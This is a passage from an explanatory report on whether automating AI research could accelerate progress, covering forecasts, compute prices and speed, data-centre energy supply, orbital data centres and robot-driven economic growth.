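Other forecasts are less dramatic. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system would be able to build its own successor without human help. Chan and colleagues extrapolate time horizons and project that AI will be able to complete research projects lasting several months by mid-2028. In an August 2025 study by METR, the median expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Superforecasters, people with unusually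 good forecasting records, gave 8%.

The recent forecasts are not fully independent. Patel relies partly on METR's assessment of Anthropic, and Chan and colleagues extrapolate METR's time horizons. If METR's measurements are misleading, both forecasts could be wrong in the same direction.

Sceptics expect slower progress. Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, argues that AI will become central to building AI, but that adding agents and compute will bring more and more waste and repetition. He compares this to the "complexity brake" of Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, who thought each advance in understanding intelligence would make the next one harder. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, judged that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress greatly. Todd thought the clearest sign of acceleration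 would be an upward bend in benchmark results. METR has since reported such a bend at Anthropic.

These forecasts mostly predict when AI will be able to do the research, not whether progress will then keep accelerating. If r is below 1, the burst of progress would gradually fade even if AI did all the research. The burst could still be large, because a leading developer could run the equivalent of millions of researchers. So Patel could be right about how soon AI will match the best researchers even if Naam is right that the loop can't sustain itself.

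### What would settle the dispute?

The most useful number we don't yet have is how much research productivity rises with each point of AI capability. Cunningham and colleagues suggest measuring it with a randomised trial. A lab could give some teams its newest model and others an older one, then compare how much each group improved the lab's algorithms rather than how many tasks it finished.

If the two models were only one point apart, the trial would have to detect a difference of 15%, which would take many teams. Models five points apart would be easier to compare, because the newer one would have to make research about 2.2 times as productive to meet the threshold. The main obstacle is that a company in a race would have to keep its best model from some of its researchers.

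Spending data would give an answer that is easier to get but rougher. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that one extra point of capability is worth about as much as running 15–30% more copies of a model. If a company divides its budget sensibly, an input's share of spending shows how much research effort depends on it. To reach the 15% threshold, the company would have to spend at least half of its research budget on running AI researchers, or all of it if the lower estimate is right. These estimates are old and combine two separate studies. Companies could easily calculate the share, but none has published it.

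The other crucial number is how fast efficiency would improve on a fixed stock of chips. Developers could test new methods in training runs of several sizes and report how much of each gain remains when the run does not grow. They could also vary the number of AI agents and experimental compute separately to see how far extra labour can make up for a shortage of chips. As a first step, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

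## What would AI gain from much cheaper and faster compute?

Cheaper compute and faster compute help AI in different ways. If the price fell a hundredfold, a developer could buy a hundred times as much compute for the same money, but each calculation would take as long as before. If each calculation took a hundredth of the time, a developer could also finish long chains of work sooner, even when each step needs the result of the last. This difference affects all three things developers do with compute.

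| Use of compute | A hundred times as much for the same money | Each step a hundred times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model | A run a hundred times as large in the same three months | The same run in under a day |
| Running experiments | A hundred tests side by side | A hundred tests in a row, each building on the last |
| Running finished models | A hundred times as many copies | The same copies, each finishing in a hundredth of the time |

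### How far off is a hundredfold fall in price?

Epoch AI calculates that the performance an average dollar of AI chip spending buys grew by 49% a year between 2023 and 2025 (90% confidence interval 36% to 66%). At that rate, a hundredfold improvement would take between eleven and twelve years. Performance per dollar barely improved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

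Lower profit margins could account for only a small part of the fall in compute prices. Google's TPU v6e gives about 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300, partly because Google gets its own chips at close to manufacturing cost, while other companies pay Nvidia's margin.

The price of a given level of ability falls much faster. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of running a model at a fixed standard of performance falls between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the standard. At those rates, a hundredfold fall takes between eight months and about two years. Chan and colleagues attribute a substantial part of the decline to better software. Someone content with last year's abilities may therefore already have seen a hundredfold fall in price, but a company training the most capable model yet still has to pay for the chips.

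The supply of compute is growing faster than its price is falling, because factories are also making more chips. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Newer chips may be more capable than their raw computing power suggests. In Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing power grew 2.6-fold.

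### Larger models and more experiments

If the whole hundredfold fall in the price of compute happened at once and developers kept their budgets the same, they could buy a hundred times as much compute. If algorithms improve threefold a year, that would add as much effective compute as about 4.2 years of algorithmic progress. The threefold rate is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues note that the compute needed to train a model to the standard of GPT-2 fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, the gain would equal nearly five years of algorithmic progress.

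Developers have also been buying more compute every year, so the frontier would move forward by less than four years. Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Better algorithms add a threefold gain each year, so effective compute grows 15-fold a year, and a hundredfold jump equals about 20 months of that growth. The jump would add about 30 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, if extra compute counts for as much as better algorithms. That is nearly twice the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8.

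A larger model also takes more compute to run. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the amount of data. If a developer had a hundred times the compute and increased both equally, it could train a model ten times as large on ten times as much data, assuming it could find that much. Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the compute for each token rises with the number of parameters in use. Each token would therefore take ten times the compute, and the developer could run only ten times as many copies of the new model as it could previously run of the old one.

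If compute became a hundred times cheaper, a laboratory could immediately run a hundred times as many experiments, or the same number at a hundred times the size. Larger experiments would help if small ones are a poor guide to what works in large models. How much research speeds up depends on whether humans or AI do the thinking. If the number of human researchers stays the same and only the compute for experiments grows, research goes about twice as fast when the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute is 0.5, and ten times as fast when it is 1. If AI does the thinking, the same fall in price also buys a hundred times as many researchers, so labour and experiments grow together and neither limits the other.

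### How many AI researchers could one company run?

Chan and colleagues estimate the size of this workforce for OpenAI in three steps.

1. The company has enough inference compute to generate about 10^13 tokens, or ten trillion, a day.
2. On a set of AI research tasks, models wrote an average of 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. Chan and colleagues treat this as one researcher's working day.
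3. Dividing the first number by the second gives 20 million researcher-equivalents.

They allow for a tenfold error either way, so the range runs from 2 million to 200 million.

The method comes from Epoch AI's October 2025 estimate of 7 million "digital workers", with a 90% interval of 400,000 to about 300 million. Most of the uncertainty comes from converting tokens into human work. People think at around 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. At that rate, OpenAI could have run about 80 million workers. But GPT-5 typically needed between 100,000 and a million tokens for a software task that takes a person an hour, which lowers the estimate to between 2.4 and 24 million. An older method compares OpenAI's chips with the computing power of a human brain and gives about 100,000 workers.

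All these figures measure the amount of work but not its quality. For their total, Chan and colleagues also assume today's running costs and count all of OpenAI's inference compute, much of which now serves paying customers.

With compute a hundred times cheaper, the central estimate rises to 2 billion, with a range of 200 million to 20 billion. If the company ran a model ten times as large at that price, it could still afford about 200 million. Frontier laboratories together employ roughly 10,000 people, by Epoch AI's count.

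A hundred times as many copies of an AI would probably not do a hundred times as much research, since some would repeat each other's work and others would wait for results. In the equation for a fully automated loop, dA/dt = c × A^(1+λ−β), a hundred times the compute multiplies the constant c by 100^λ. Progress becomes a hundred times faster if λ is 1, but only ten times faster if λ is ½.

A one-off fall in the price of compute does not change the power on A, so it cannot make a weak loop self-sustaining. If λ is ½ and β is 1, progress starts out ten times faster, but its pace drops by 29% with each doubling of algorithmic efficiency and returns to the original level after six or seven doublings. If λ is larger than β, the loop would accelerate anyway, and cheap compute makes this happen much sooner.

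Even a λ of ½ may be too high for such a sudden change, because nobody has had to find useful work for a hundred times as many researchers overnight. According to Chan and colleagues, the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow a hundredfold. Trammell thinks the tools for dividing up and coordinating research have usually kept up with the number of researchers. Anthropic's software for running agents in teams is a current example of such tools.

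### Why extra chips don't always add speed

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. For every token, the chips have to read the model's parameters from memory, and on ordinary AI chips this reading usually takes longer than the arithmetic.

Splitting a model across more chips speeds it up, but the time they take to exchange results limits the gain. Suppose a model uses 100 billion parameters per token and each takes up one byte. A chip that reads 8 trillion bytes a second can read them all 80 times a second, so it writes at most 80 tokens a second. Twenty chips that each read a twentieth of the model at the same time would raise the limit to 1,600, but they also have to combine their results at every layer. If there are 100 layers, with two exchanges per layer that take five millionths of a second each, the exchanges add a thousandth of a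 second to every token. The twenty chips then write about 615 tokens a second, and no number of chips could write more than 1,000.

AI providers also have to trade speed against cost. Once a chip has read a set of parameters, it can use them for many customers' requests at the same time. Processing requests in large groups makes each token cheaper but slows down each answer. A provider that wants the fastest answers has to serve fewer people per chip.

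Training has a similar problem, because each update to the model has to finish before the next one starts. More chips shorten a training run of a fixed size. Training GPT-3 took two weeks in 2020, and Epoch AI calculates that the same run would take less than two hours on xAI's Colossus supercomputer. But as developers divide each update among more chips, the chips spend more of their time exchanging data.

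The hundredfold case would run into this limit on data movement. xAI's Grok 4, the largest training run in Epoch AI's figures, took about 5 × 10^26 operations, so a run a hundred times as large would take about 5 × 10^28. Epoch AI earlier estimated, in a passage quoted on the blog Strange Loop Canon, that data movement starts to limit training at 2 × 10^28 operations and that there is a "latency wall" at 2 × 10^31. Besides cheap chips, the larger run might therefore need faster connections, more time or a method that requires less communication.

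### How fast can models think now?

In August 2026 OpenAI began offering a version of GPT-5.6 Sol that writes up to 750 tokens a second, up to 14 times as fast as its standard service (OpenAI, *Previewing Ultrafast mode*, 2026). It runs on Cerebras chips, each the size of a whole silicon wafer, the disc that manufacturers normally cut into many chips. *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast with OpenAI* (Er, 2026) explains that each chip has 44 gigabytes of very fast memory. The model's parameters stay on the chips, and the work passes from one chip to the next.

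Ordinary chips have since become much faster too. GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast, which came out in October, runs on Nvidia's Blackwell chips and writes up to eight times as fast as the standard version. OpenAI used its own models to improve the software that runs it, according to *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast* (Harris, 2026). This is a small example of AI making AI faster on existing hardware.

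Small models can far exceed these speeds. TrendForce's *Inference Economy Arrives* (2026) describes a chip from the startup Taalas that generates 16,960 tokens a second for a single user, about 48 times as many as Nvidia's B200, but with a model of only 8 billion parameters. Lagonsin's *Gimlet & Cerebras to deliver AI inference at speed* (2026) reports that Cerebras and the cloud company Gimlet are aiming for up to 3,000 tokens a second.

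If a model needs as many tokens as GPT-5, which uses 100,000 to a million for an hour of human work, then at 750 tokens a second it works about 3 to 27 times as fast as a person, finishing that hour's work in 2 to 22 minutes. Comparing token speeds alone gives a figure of about 90 times, since a person thinking at 380 words a minute gets through about eight tokens a second. That figure is higher because it leaves out that models often need far more tokens than people do for the same work.

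Finishing a task also involves more than writing tokens. In Cerebras's own test on professional work such as reports and financial models, GPT-5.6 Sol finished 5.6 times as fast in the new mode. If it wrote 14 times as fast throughout, Amdahl's law implies that it had spent about 12% of the original time on other things, such as waiting for software tools. Even if it wrote tokens instantly, it would then finish these tasks less than nine times as fast as it originally did.

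Stratechery's *The Inference Shift* argues that speed matters mainly when a person is waiting for the answer, and that its current value in coding is temporary. An agent that works overnight can use slower, cheaper chips. This argument works well for routine tasks but less well for research. If an agent has to think, run a test and think again a hundred times, a hundred slow copies can't divide up the steps, because each step depends on the one before. Faster chips shorten every step, and so shorten each round of AI improvement.

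### Clinical trials and factories

Much of the world's work takes time that computers can't shorten. Suppose a new drug takes ten years to develop, with two years for reading, design and analysis and eight for laboratory work and trials. If AI did the reading, design and analysis a hundred times faster, the drug would still take just over eight years. A trial that checks whether patients are alive after five years can't be completed in less than five years.

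Better thinking might help drug development more than faster thinking. An AI system could pick drugs that are less likely to fail, run several trials at once or find an early sign that predicts the final result. Each would save years, but researchers would need patients and time to show that the early sign was reliable. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* therefore treats the share of tasks AI can do as something to measure separately in each field, from cancer drugs to software. Chan and colleagues add that supply chains for special materials and regulatory compliance could slow even superhuman systems.

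The same delays affect the supply of compute. A better chip design doesn't help until a factory makes it, and new factories take years to build. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) explains that one company, TSMC, makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, one company supplies the machines that print their finest features, and three make most of the fast memory they need. Output can grow only as fast as the slowest of these suppliers. In late 2025, memory was perhaps the tightest limit.

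### Would developers spend less?

A lower price reduces total spending only if use grows by a smaller factor than the price falls. If compute became a hundred times cheaper and people used ten times as much, they would spend a tenth as much as now. If they used a thousand times as much, they would spend ten times more. The economist William Stanley Jevons described the second pattern in 1865, when more efficient steam engines were increasing Britain's consumption of coal.

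AI has followed the second pattern so far. Epoch AI's figures show that quarterly spending on AI chips, adjusted for inflation, rose from about $3.8 billion at the start of 2023 to $60 billion at the end of 2025. Each dollar also bought about 2.5 times as much performance, so buyers got roughly 40 times as much compute per quarter.

Cheaper chips can't have caused most of the rise in spending. Spending rose sevenfold between early 2023 and mid-2024, when performance per dollar hardly changed. It then slightly more than doubled by the end of 2025, while performance per dollar also more than doubled. Better models are a more likely cause of the early boom, since they gave customers more reasons to buy. The price of running a model at a given standard also fell, largely because of software, and this probably helped.

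The evidence is stronger that developers would use more compute if it were cheaper. Leaders at most major AI companies say they want more chips than they can get. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026, compared with $433 million for all of 2023. OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at customer prices, has recently been doubling about every month. Total power use has also kept rising, even though each generation of chips does more work per watt.

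Budgets can't grow at this pace for long. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* showed that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations within months. After that, they have to borrow, draw on savings or raise money from investors. A large fall in the price of compute would let supply keep growing after budgets stopped growing. If spending stayed flat, a hundredfold fall in price would increase the computing power sold each quarter as much as five more years of growth at the present rate would.

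## What would much cheaper energy change?

A data centre that draws one gigawatt all year uses 8.76 million megawatt-hours of electricity. At $60 per megawatt-hour, that costs about $526 million. Epoch AI estimates that a typical American AI data centre of this size costs its owner about $8.5 billion a year, with the price of the chips and buildings spread over their working lives, so electricity is about 6% of the total. Epoch AI's model assumes a higher price ($83 per megawatt-hour), some extra power for cooling, and servers that draw 71% of their full power on average. Under those assumptions, electricity costs about $590 million, or 7% of the total.

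Free electricity would therefore make compute only about 7% cheaper. At the recent pace of improvement in AI chips, buyers get a similar gain about every two months. Keeping chips for longer would save more. In Epoch AI's model, the yearly cost falls to about $7 billion if chips last seven years, which saves two and a half times the power bill.

Other estimates give electricity a larger share. Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* reports that a gigawatt of Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems costs $1.3 billion a year to power, with hardware depreciation about six times as high. That makes electricity about 14% of the two costs combined. The chip analyst Dylan Patel told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in March 2026 that energy is 10–15% of the total cost now, and might reach 30% if Nvidia's profit margins shrank.

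The price of electricity would matter far more if the other costs of compute fell. If they fell a hundredfold and each calculation took as much energy as before, the yearly cost in Epoch AI's model would drop from $8.5 billion to about $670 million. Compute would be only about 13 times cheaper, and electricity would make up almost nine-tenths of the remaining cost. Reducing the cost further would require cheaper electricity or more efficient chips. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts the improvement in energy efficiency at roughly 40% a year, and at that rate a hundredfold gain takes almost 14 years.

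There would also have to be enough power. AI data centres had a total capacity of about 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025. A hundred times as many of the same chips would need about 3,000 gigawatts, and the world's power stations produce about 3,700 gigawatts on average.

### Why waiting costs more than power

The Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* estimates that opening a year late costs a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its life. At $60 per megawatt-hour, that money would buy more than nine years of the centre's electricity.

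An owner in this position should gladly pay extra for power that arrives sooner. Dylan Patel calculates that doubling the price of power would raise the hourly cost of one of Nvidia's older Hopper chips only from $1.40 to $1.50. Expensive generators would also add little to the total, since generators and turbines make up about 6% of the cost of building a data centre, according to figures from the research firm Bernstein reported in *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*.

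Getting a grid connection can take years. Before a new power plant or data centre connects, the grid operator simulates its effect at peak demand and works out which lines and substations need upgrades. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026) reports that the median American power plant waited less than 20 months in 2005 and 55 months in 2023. Operators take requests in order and charge almost nothing for a place in the queue, so developers submit speculative and duplicate requests. In October 2025, data centres with a total demand of 143.5 gigawatts were waiting to connect to the main Texas grid, whose record demand was 85.9 gigawatts. Across the country, developers have withdrawn 72% of the requests they have made since 2000. Each withdrawal can force the operator to repeat its studies of the projects behind it.

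*Works in Progress* proposes auctioning places in a faster queue. It also recommends that other grids copy Texas, which lets a new power plant connect before the upgrades are ready if its operator agrees to switch it off when the network is full.

Some companies build their own power plants instead. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI could reportedly draw only 8 megawatts from the grid at its Memphis data centre, so it installed 422 megawatts of gas turbines there. But buyers also have to wait for turbines. Small ones take 18 to 24 months from order to operation, and the larger, more efficient combined-cycle plants take 36 to 48 months, according to Epoch AI's *Is almost everyone wrong about America’s AI power problem?* (2025).

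Even with faster access to power, some data centres would still open late. Martucci (2026), in *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles*, describes shortages of skilled workers and equipment, as well as local opposition. The Information also reports delays in installing water cooling and getting new chips to run.

### Is power the real limit on AI?

Many people in the AI industry think that energy limits how much compute they can build. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that every future data centre will be "power-limited", and Mark Zuckerberg has said that Meta would build bigger clusters if it could get the energy. In March 2025, *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argued that electricity constrained American compute more than chips or data did.

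Musk made the same case in February 2026, in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Elon Musk*. He argued that chip production is growing exponentially while electricity production outside China is almost flat. Private power plants don't solve the problem, because turbine makers are sold out until 2030 and only three companies in the world cast the specialised blades and vanes. A data centre also needs much more generating capacity than its chips use. Musk adds 40% for cooling on the hottest days and another 20–25% so that some generators can stop for repairs.

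Epoch AI disagrees. It argues that American power supply stayed flat for decades because demand was flat, and that real electricity prices barely changed in twenty years. It assumes that American AI will need 100 gigawatts by 2030 and finds several ways to supply it.

- Gas: two of the three largest turbine makers plan to produce over 200 gigawatts of turbines by 2030.
- Solar: at the 2024 pace, the United States would add 200 gigawatts of panels in five years, enough to support about 40 gigawatts of data centres.
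- Flexible demand: power companies build for the few hours a year when demand peaks, and have capacity to spare the rest of the time. One study found that if data centres cut their yearly consumption by just 0.25%, at the right moments, the existing grid could supply about 76 gigawatts more.

Epoch AI therefore expects power shortages to delay construction by months, not years. Dylan Patel is even less worried. He counts more than a dozen companies, besides the big turbine makers, that sell other gas-powered generators, including ship engines and fuel cells. These are less efficient, but AI companies can afford the extra cost. He thinks chip factories will set the limit, at about 200 gigawatts of new chips a year by the end of the decade.

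Some of Epoch AI's numbers are optimistic. Turbine makers get only 20–40% of their revenue from American customers. The same share of the 200 gigawatts would be 40 to 80 gigawatts, and AI would have to compete for that with every other user. Nobody has tried flexible demand on anything like this scale. Still, growth so far supports the view that companies can work around the shortage. Epoch AI found in September 2026 that the power capacity of the largest AI data centre had doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

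The shortage could get worse. According to Arshad (2026), in *A ‘mismatch in timing’*, data centres' demand for power is growing 19% a year and the grid only 2%. Dylan Patel estimates that data centres use 3–4% of American power, so their growth currently takes up about a third of the grid's growth. He expects their share to reach 10% by 2028. At that share, growing 19% a year would take up nearly all of the grid's growth.

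### Gas, solar and nuclear power

Some of the sources that can supply AI soonest, most clearly gas, could not make energy very cheap. Even an efficient gas plant burns about 6.5 million British thermal units (Btu) per megawatt-hour, so at $4 per million Btu, the fuel alone costs $26 per megawatt-hour. The National Center for Energy Analytics, a think tank that favours gas, estimates that AI will require American gas production to rise by 10–20%. New export terminals will require a similar increase, and the added demand could push up the price of gas. Turbines are also getting more expensive, as GE Vernova raises its prices.

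Solar power has no fuel cost. The average cost of electricity from large solar farms worldwide fell from 41.7 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2010 to 4.3 cents ($43 per megawatt-hour) in 2024, according to an essay by mariohsouto (2026). That cost is for electricity that is available only while the sun shines.

A rough calculation shows what steady solar power might cost. Panels in a sunny place produce about a quarter of their maximum output on average, so a one-gigawatt data centre needs four gigawatts of panels, plus perhaps 16 gigawatt-hours of batteries for the night. If panels cost $1,000 per kilowatt to install and batteries $125 per kilowatt-hour, the equipment costs $6 billion. With a yearly charge of 8% for interest and replacement, the electricity costs about $55 per megawatt-hour, before battery losses and backup for cloudy weeks. Halving the cost of the equipment would halve the cost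 of the electricity. Since battery prices fell by 98.8% between 1990 and 2024, solar power could plausibly become very cheap.

Land and permits are harder to get. Four gigawatts of panels cover about 120 square kilometres, twice the area of Manhattan. Epoch AI cites a proposal for off-grid sites in the American Southwest powered by solar panels, batteries and some gas. It estimates that a large site could start up in about two years, and that such sites could supply over 1,000 gigawatts in total. But in December 2025 Epoch AI knew of no plans for a gigawatt-scale data centre powered mainly by solar.

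Nuclear fission uses cheap fuel but needs an expensive plant. The two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia cost about $35 billion for 2.2 gigawatts, or roughly $16,000 per kilowatt. At the same yearly charge of 8%, and with the reactors running 90% of the time, construction alone adds about $160 to the cost of each megawatt-hour. To sell power at $20 per megawatt-hour, a reactor would have to cost less than $2,000 per kilowatt to build, even if its fuel and staff were free.

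Developers of advanced reactors hope to save money by making smaller, standard units in factories, but none has yet shown that this works at scale. Google and the reactor company Kairos Power agreed in 2024 to aim for a first reactor by 2030 and 500 megawatts by 2035, half of what one large AI data centre uses. Even Simon Irish, who runs a reactor company, argues in *The grid will fall short of AI’s power needs* (2026) that no single energy source is quick to build, reliably available and large enough to meet demand. He thinks flexible demand, upgrades to existing plants and new transmission lines will be worthwhile however much demand grows.

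Fusion is further off. In 2022 an American laboratory got 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy from a 2.05-megajoule laser pulse, but the lasers drew around 300 megajoules from the grid. The startup Helion has contracted to supply Microsoft with electricity from 2028, and Commonwealth Fusion Systems plans a plant in Virginia for the early 2030s. Fusion fuel would cost almost nothing, but fuel is already a small part of the cost of fission power. The same $2,000 limit applies, and a fusion plant may be more complicated to build.

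### Data centres in orbit

Solar panels in a suitable orbit are in sunlight nearly all the time. Musk estimates that they produce five times as much power as panels on the ground and need no batteries. In February 2026 he predicted that orbit would be the cheapest place to put AI within 36 months.

Launch costs would have to fall a lot first. In *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (2025), Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues at Google calculate that power in orbit would cost roughly as much as on the ground if launches cost $200 per kilogram. At $300 per kilogram, which they think possible by the mid-2030s, power would cost about $1,200 per kilowatt each year, or $137 per megawatt-hour. That is more than twice the $60 price.

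Putting data centers in orbit could save more on construction. *Orbital Data Centers* (2026) puts the cost of buildings, cooling and electrical equipment on the ground at $10,000 to $40,000 per kilowatt. Van Berkel (2026) calculates in *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* that launching a gigawatt of satellites at $200 per kilogram would cost $2 billion, or $2,000 per kilowatt, not counting the cost of building them. The estimate relies on Musk's claim that each tonne of satellite can supply 100 kilowatts. By van Berkel's figures, SpaceX's V3 Starlink satellites supply only half as much per tonne, and they don't carry racks of AI chips.

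Communication is a more serious problem, because a large training run needs thousands of racks of chips to exchange data constantly. Van Berkel compares 8,000 racks on the ground with 8,000 satellites connected by lasers of the kind Starlink uses. The satellite network could carry at most about a thousandth as much data between its two halves, and by a rough estimate, training would cost at least a hundred times more. Much faster lasers would narrow the gap but not close it. Van Berkel considers competitive training in orbit unlikely even within ten years, but thinks inference could work if each model fits on one satellite. Dylan Patel doubts that the leading models will fit, since developers increasingly spread them over hundreds of chips.

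Repairs are another difficulty for orbital data centres. According to Dylan Patel, technicians have to remove about 15% of Nvidia's Blackwell chips after installation, sometimes just to plug them back in. Musk proposes running the chips on the ground until the faulty ones have failed. Dylan Patel objects that testing them, taking them apart and launching them might take six months, a tenth of their useful life. He expects orbital data centres to make sense eventually, but not this decade.

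In November 2026 American regulators allowed SpaceX to launch up to a million data-centre satellites. Newsweek's *FCC Approves 1 Million SpaceX Satellites as China AI Race Heats Up* reports that the company must start by November 2033, deploy 10% of the satellites by 2035 and deploy half by November 2038. If each satellite supplied 100 kilowatts, the total would be 10 gigawatts by 2035 and 50 by 2038. SpaceX may move faster than these deadlines require, but Musk's forecast of a few hundred gigawatts a year by about 2031 is far more ambitious.

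### What cheap energy would do outside AI

Data centres use about 1.5% of the world's electricity, and AI data centres use a third of that, according to Our World in Data. So if all electricity became very cheap, most of the benefit would go to other users. The table gives round figures for five products that take a lot of energy to make.

| Product | Electricity needed | Cost of electricity at $60 per MWh | Approximate total cost today |
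|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh water from the sea, per cubic metre | 3.5 kWh | $0.21 | $0.50–1 |
| Aluminium, per tonne | 14 MWh | $840 | $2,500 |
| Ammonia for fertiliser, made with electricity, per tonne | 10 MWh | $600 | $800–1,200 |
| Synthetic jet fuel, per litre | 20 kWh | $1.20 | $2–4 |
| Removing carbon dioxide from air, per tonne | 2 MWh | $120 | $500–1,000 |

Free electricity would make aluminium about a third cheaper. It would help coastal cities that depend on desalination, but it would help few farms. If desalinated water costs 70 cents per cubic metre, free electricity would lower that to about 50. Growing a tonne of wheat takes around 1,000 cubic metres of water, so irrigating it only with desalinated water would still cost about $500, roughly twice what the wheat sells for.

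The cost of making ammonia and synthetic fuel depends more on the price of power. At $60 per megawatt-hour, the electricity for a litre of synthetic jet fuel costs about twice as much as a litre of ordinary jet fuel did in 2025. At $10, the electricity would cost 20 cents, and most of the remaining cost would be equipment.

That equipment has to run most of the time to pay for itself. To make ammonia without natural gas, a factory uses an electrolyser to split hydrogen from water. If an electrolyser costs $2,000 per kilowatt and the owner pays 10% of that each year, it adds about $230 to the cost of a tonne of ammonia when it runs around the clock. If it runs only a quarter of the time, when solar power is plentiful, it adds over $900. Cheap power at midday is therefore much less useful than cheap power all day. Texas already has cheaper power at midday. As its maximum solar output rose from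 4 gigawatts in late 2020 to nearly 30 in 2025, the price of power at 1 p.m. fell from 93% to 39% of the price in the most expensive hour.

Equipment costs hold back carbon removal even more. Even with free electricity, removing a tonne of carbon dioxide from the air would cost hundreds of dollars. People emit about 40 billion tonnes a year, and removing all of it at 2 megawatt-hours per tonne would also take about two and a half times the electricity the world now generates.

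When energy became cheaper in the past, people used much more of it. The economic historians Roger Fouquet and Peter Pearson estimated that artificial light in Britain cost less than a three-thousandth as much in 2000 as in 1800, while total use grew 25,000-fold. Total spending on light therefore rose about eightfold. Use also grew because the population increased and the average person became about 15 times richer.

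Between 1950 and 1970, the real price of electricity for American households roughly halved, and the country's generation more than quadrupled as families bought refrigerators, air conditioners and washing machines. From 2005 to 2023, real prices were almost steady, no comparably important appliances appeared, and electricity use hardly grew. A future fall in price would probably have its largest effect where people could also afford new equipment that uses electricity. That equipment would be easier to afford if machines could build the power plants and factories themselves.

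## Could the whole economy accelerate as well?

A software intelligence explosion would run on a fixed stock of chips. If AI could also design better chips and run the factories that make them, the stock would grow too, and the robots in those factories could build many other things. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), a rough research note from Forethought, estimates how likely each feedback loop (software, chip design and chip production) is to sustain accelerating progress by itself.

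| Loop | What AI does | Returns to effort (r) | Odds of acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Finds better algorithms and data | About 1, perhaps slightly higher | 50% |
| Chip technology | Designs better chips and better ways to make them | About 4, or somewhat less | 65% |
| Chip production | Directs robots that build factories, chips and more robots | Above 1 | 80% |

The estimate of r for chip technology starts from the recent record, in which performance per dollar doubled about five times for each doubling of research inputs. Human thinking makes up perhaps 60% of those inputs, which lowers r to about 3. But better chips can both run more copies of a model and train a more capable one, which might raise r to 6. The three then reduce it to about 4 because the easiest improvements come first, and a little further because some experts think current chip technology is close to its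 limits.

Chip production is more likely to accelerate because the argument for it is simpler. Doubling the number of robots doubles how many they can build, so r starts at about 1, and any improvement in the robots raises it. Scarce raw materials could lower it, although innovation has more than made up for scarcity in the past.

The odds rise to 75% for software and chip technology together and 90% for all three loops. If the loops were independent, the chance that at least one accelerates would be higher, about 83% for the first two and 96% for all three. But one failure could weaken several loops. For example, all three would be weaker if extra intelligence turned out to be of little use in research. The estimates leave out regulation and any other human decision to slow down.

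None of these odds concern speed, and both chip loops have to wait for factories.

### How fast could robots multiply?

The speed of the production loop depends on how long an automated economy would take to build a copy of itself. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, calculates this from the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. The tables show, for example, how much steel, power and machinery it takes to make more of each. Binder replaces the workers in the calculation with robots and chips, then uses a method from von Neumann to find the fastest rate at which the whole system could grow.

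If robots supplied the labor and output were reinvested rather than consumed, the production methods of 2017 would double output about once a year without any new technology. Even with construction delays, doubling would take well under two years. Today's economy grows much more slowly because it consumes about four-fifths of what it makes. Most investment only replaces worn-out equipment, because there are no workers to staff extra factories. Robots would remove that limit. A $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of a worker who costs $30 an hour pays for itself after 1,000 hours, or about six weeks.

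The boom would start slowly, because there are few robots today and few machine tools to make them. In Binder's simulations, total production takes several years to double. Electricity generation doubles in about four years and again in another two. If half of all output then went to people instead of new factories, the economy would double every 20 months and grow tenfold in about five and a half years. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than tenfold growth.

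All of this assumes AI that can do any human cognitive work cheaply and can also control robots. Binder argues that the hardware is already good enough, since people have used remote manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s. Even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would hardly change the growth rate. But the result depends on whether robots could do every job in these industries, and the tables can't show that because they describe industries full of human workers.

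### How weak loops can reinforce each other

Research across the whole economy has much lower returns than research on chips. The best estimate of r for the United States is about 0.32, so automated research alone would fade. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, show how reinvestment can make up the difference. Suppose machines do all the work and output is

Y = A × K^κ

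where K is the stock of machines, including chips and robots, and A is the level of technology. The power kappa (κ) is 1 if twice as many machines make twice as much. Growth is super-exponential whenever r + κ is above 1, so with an r of 0.32, κ only has to exceed 0.68.

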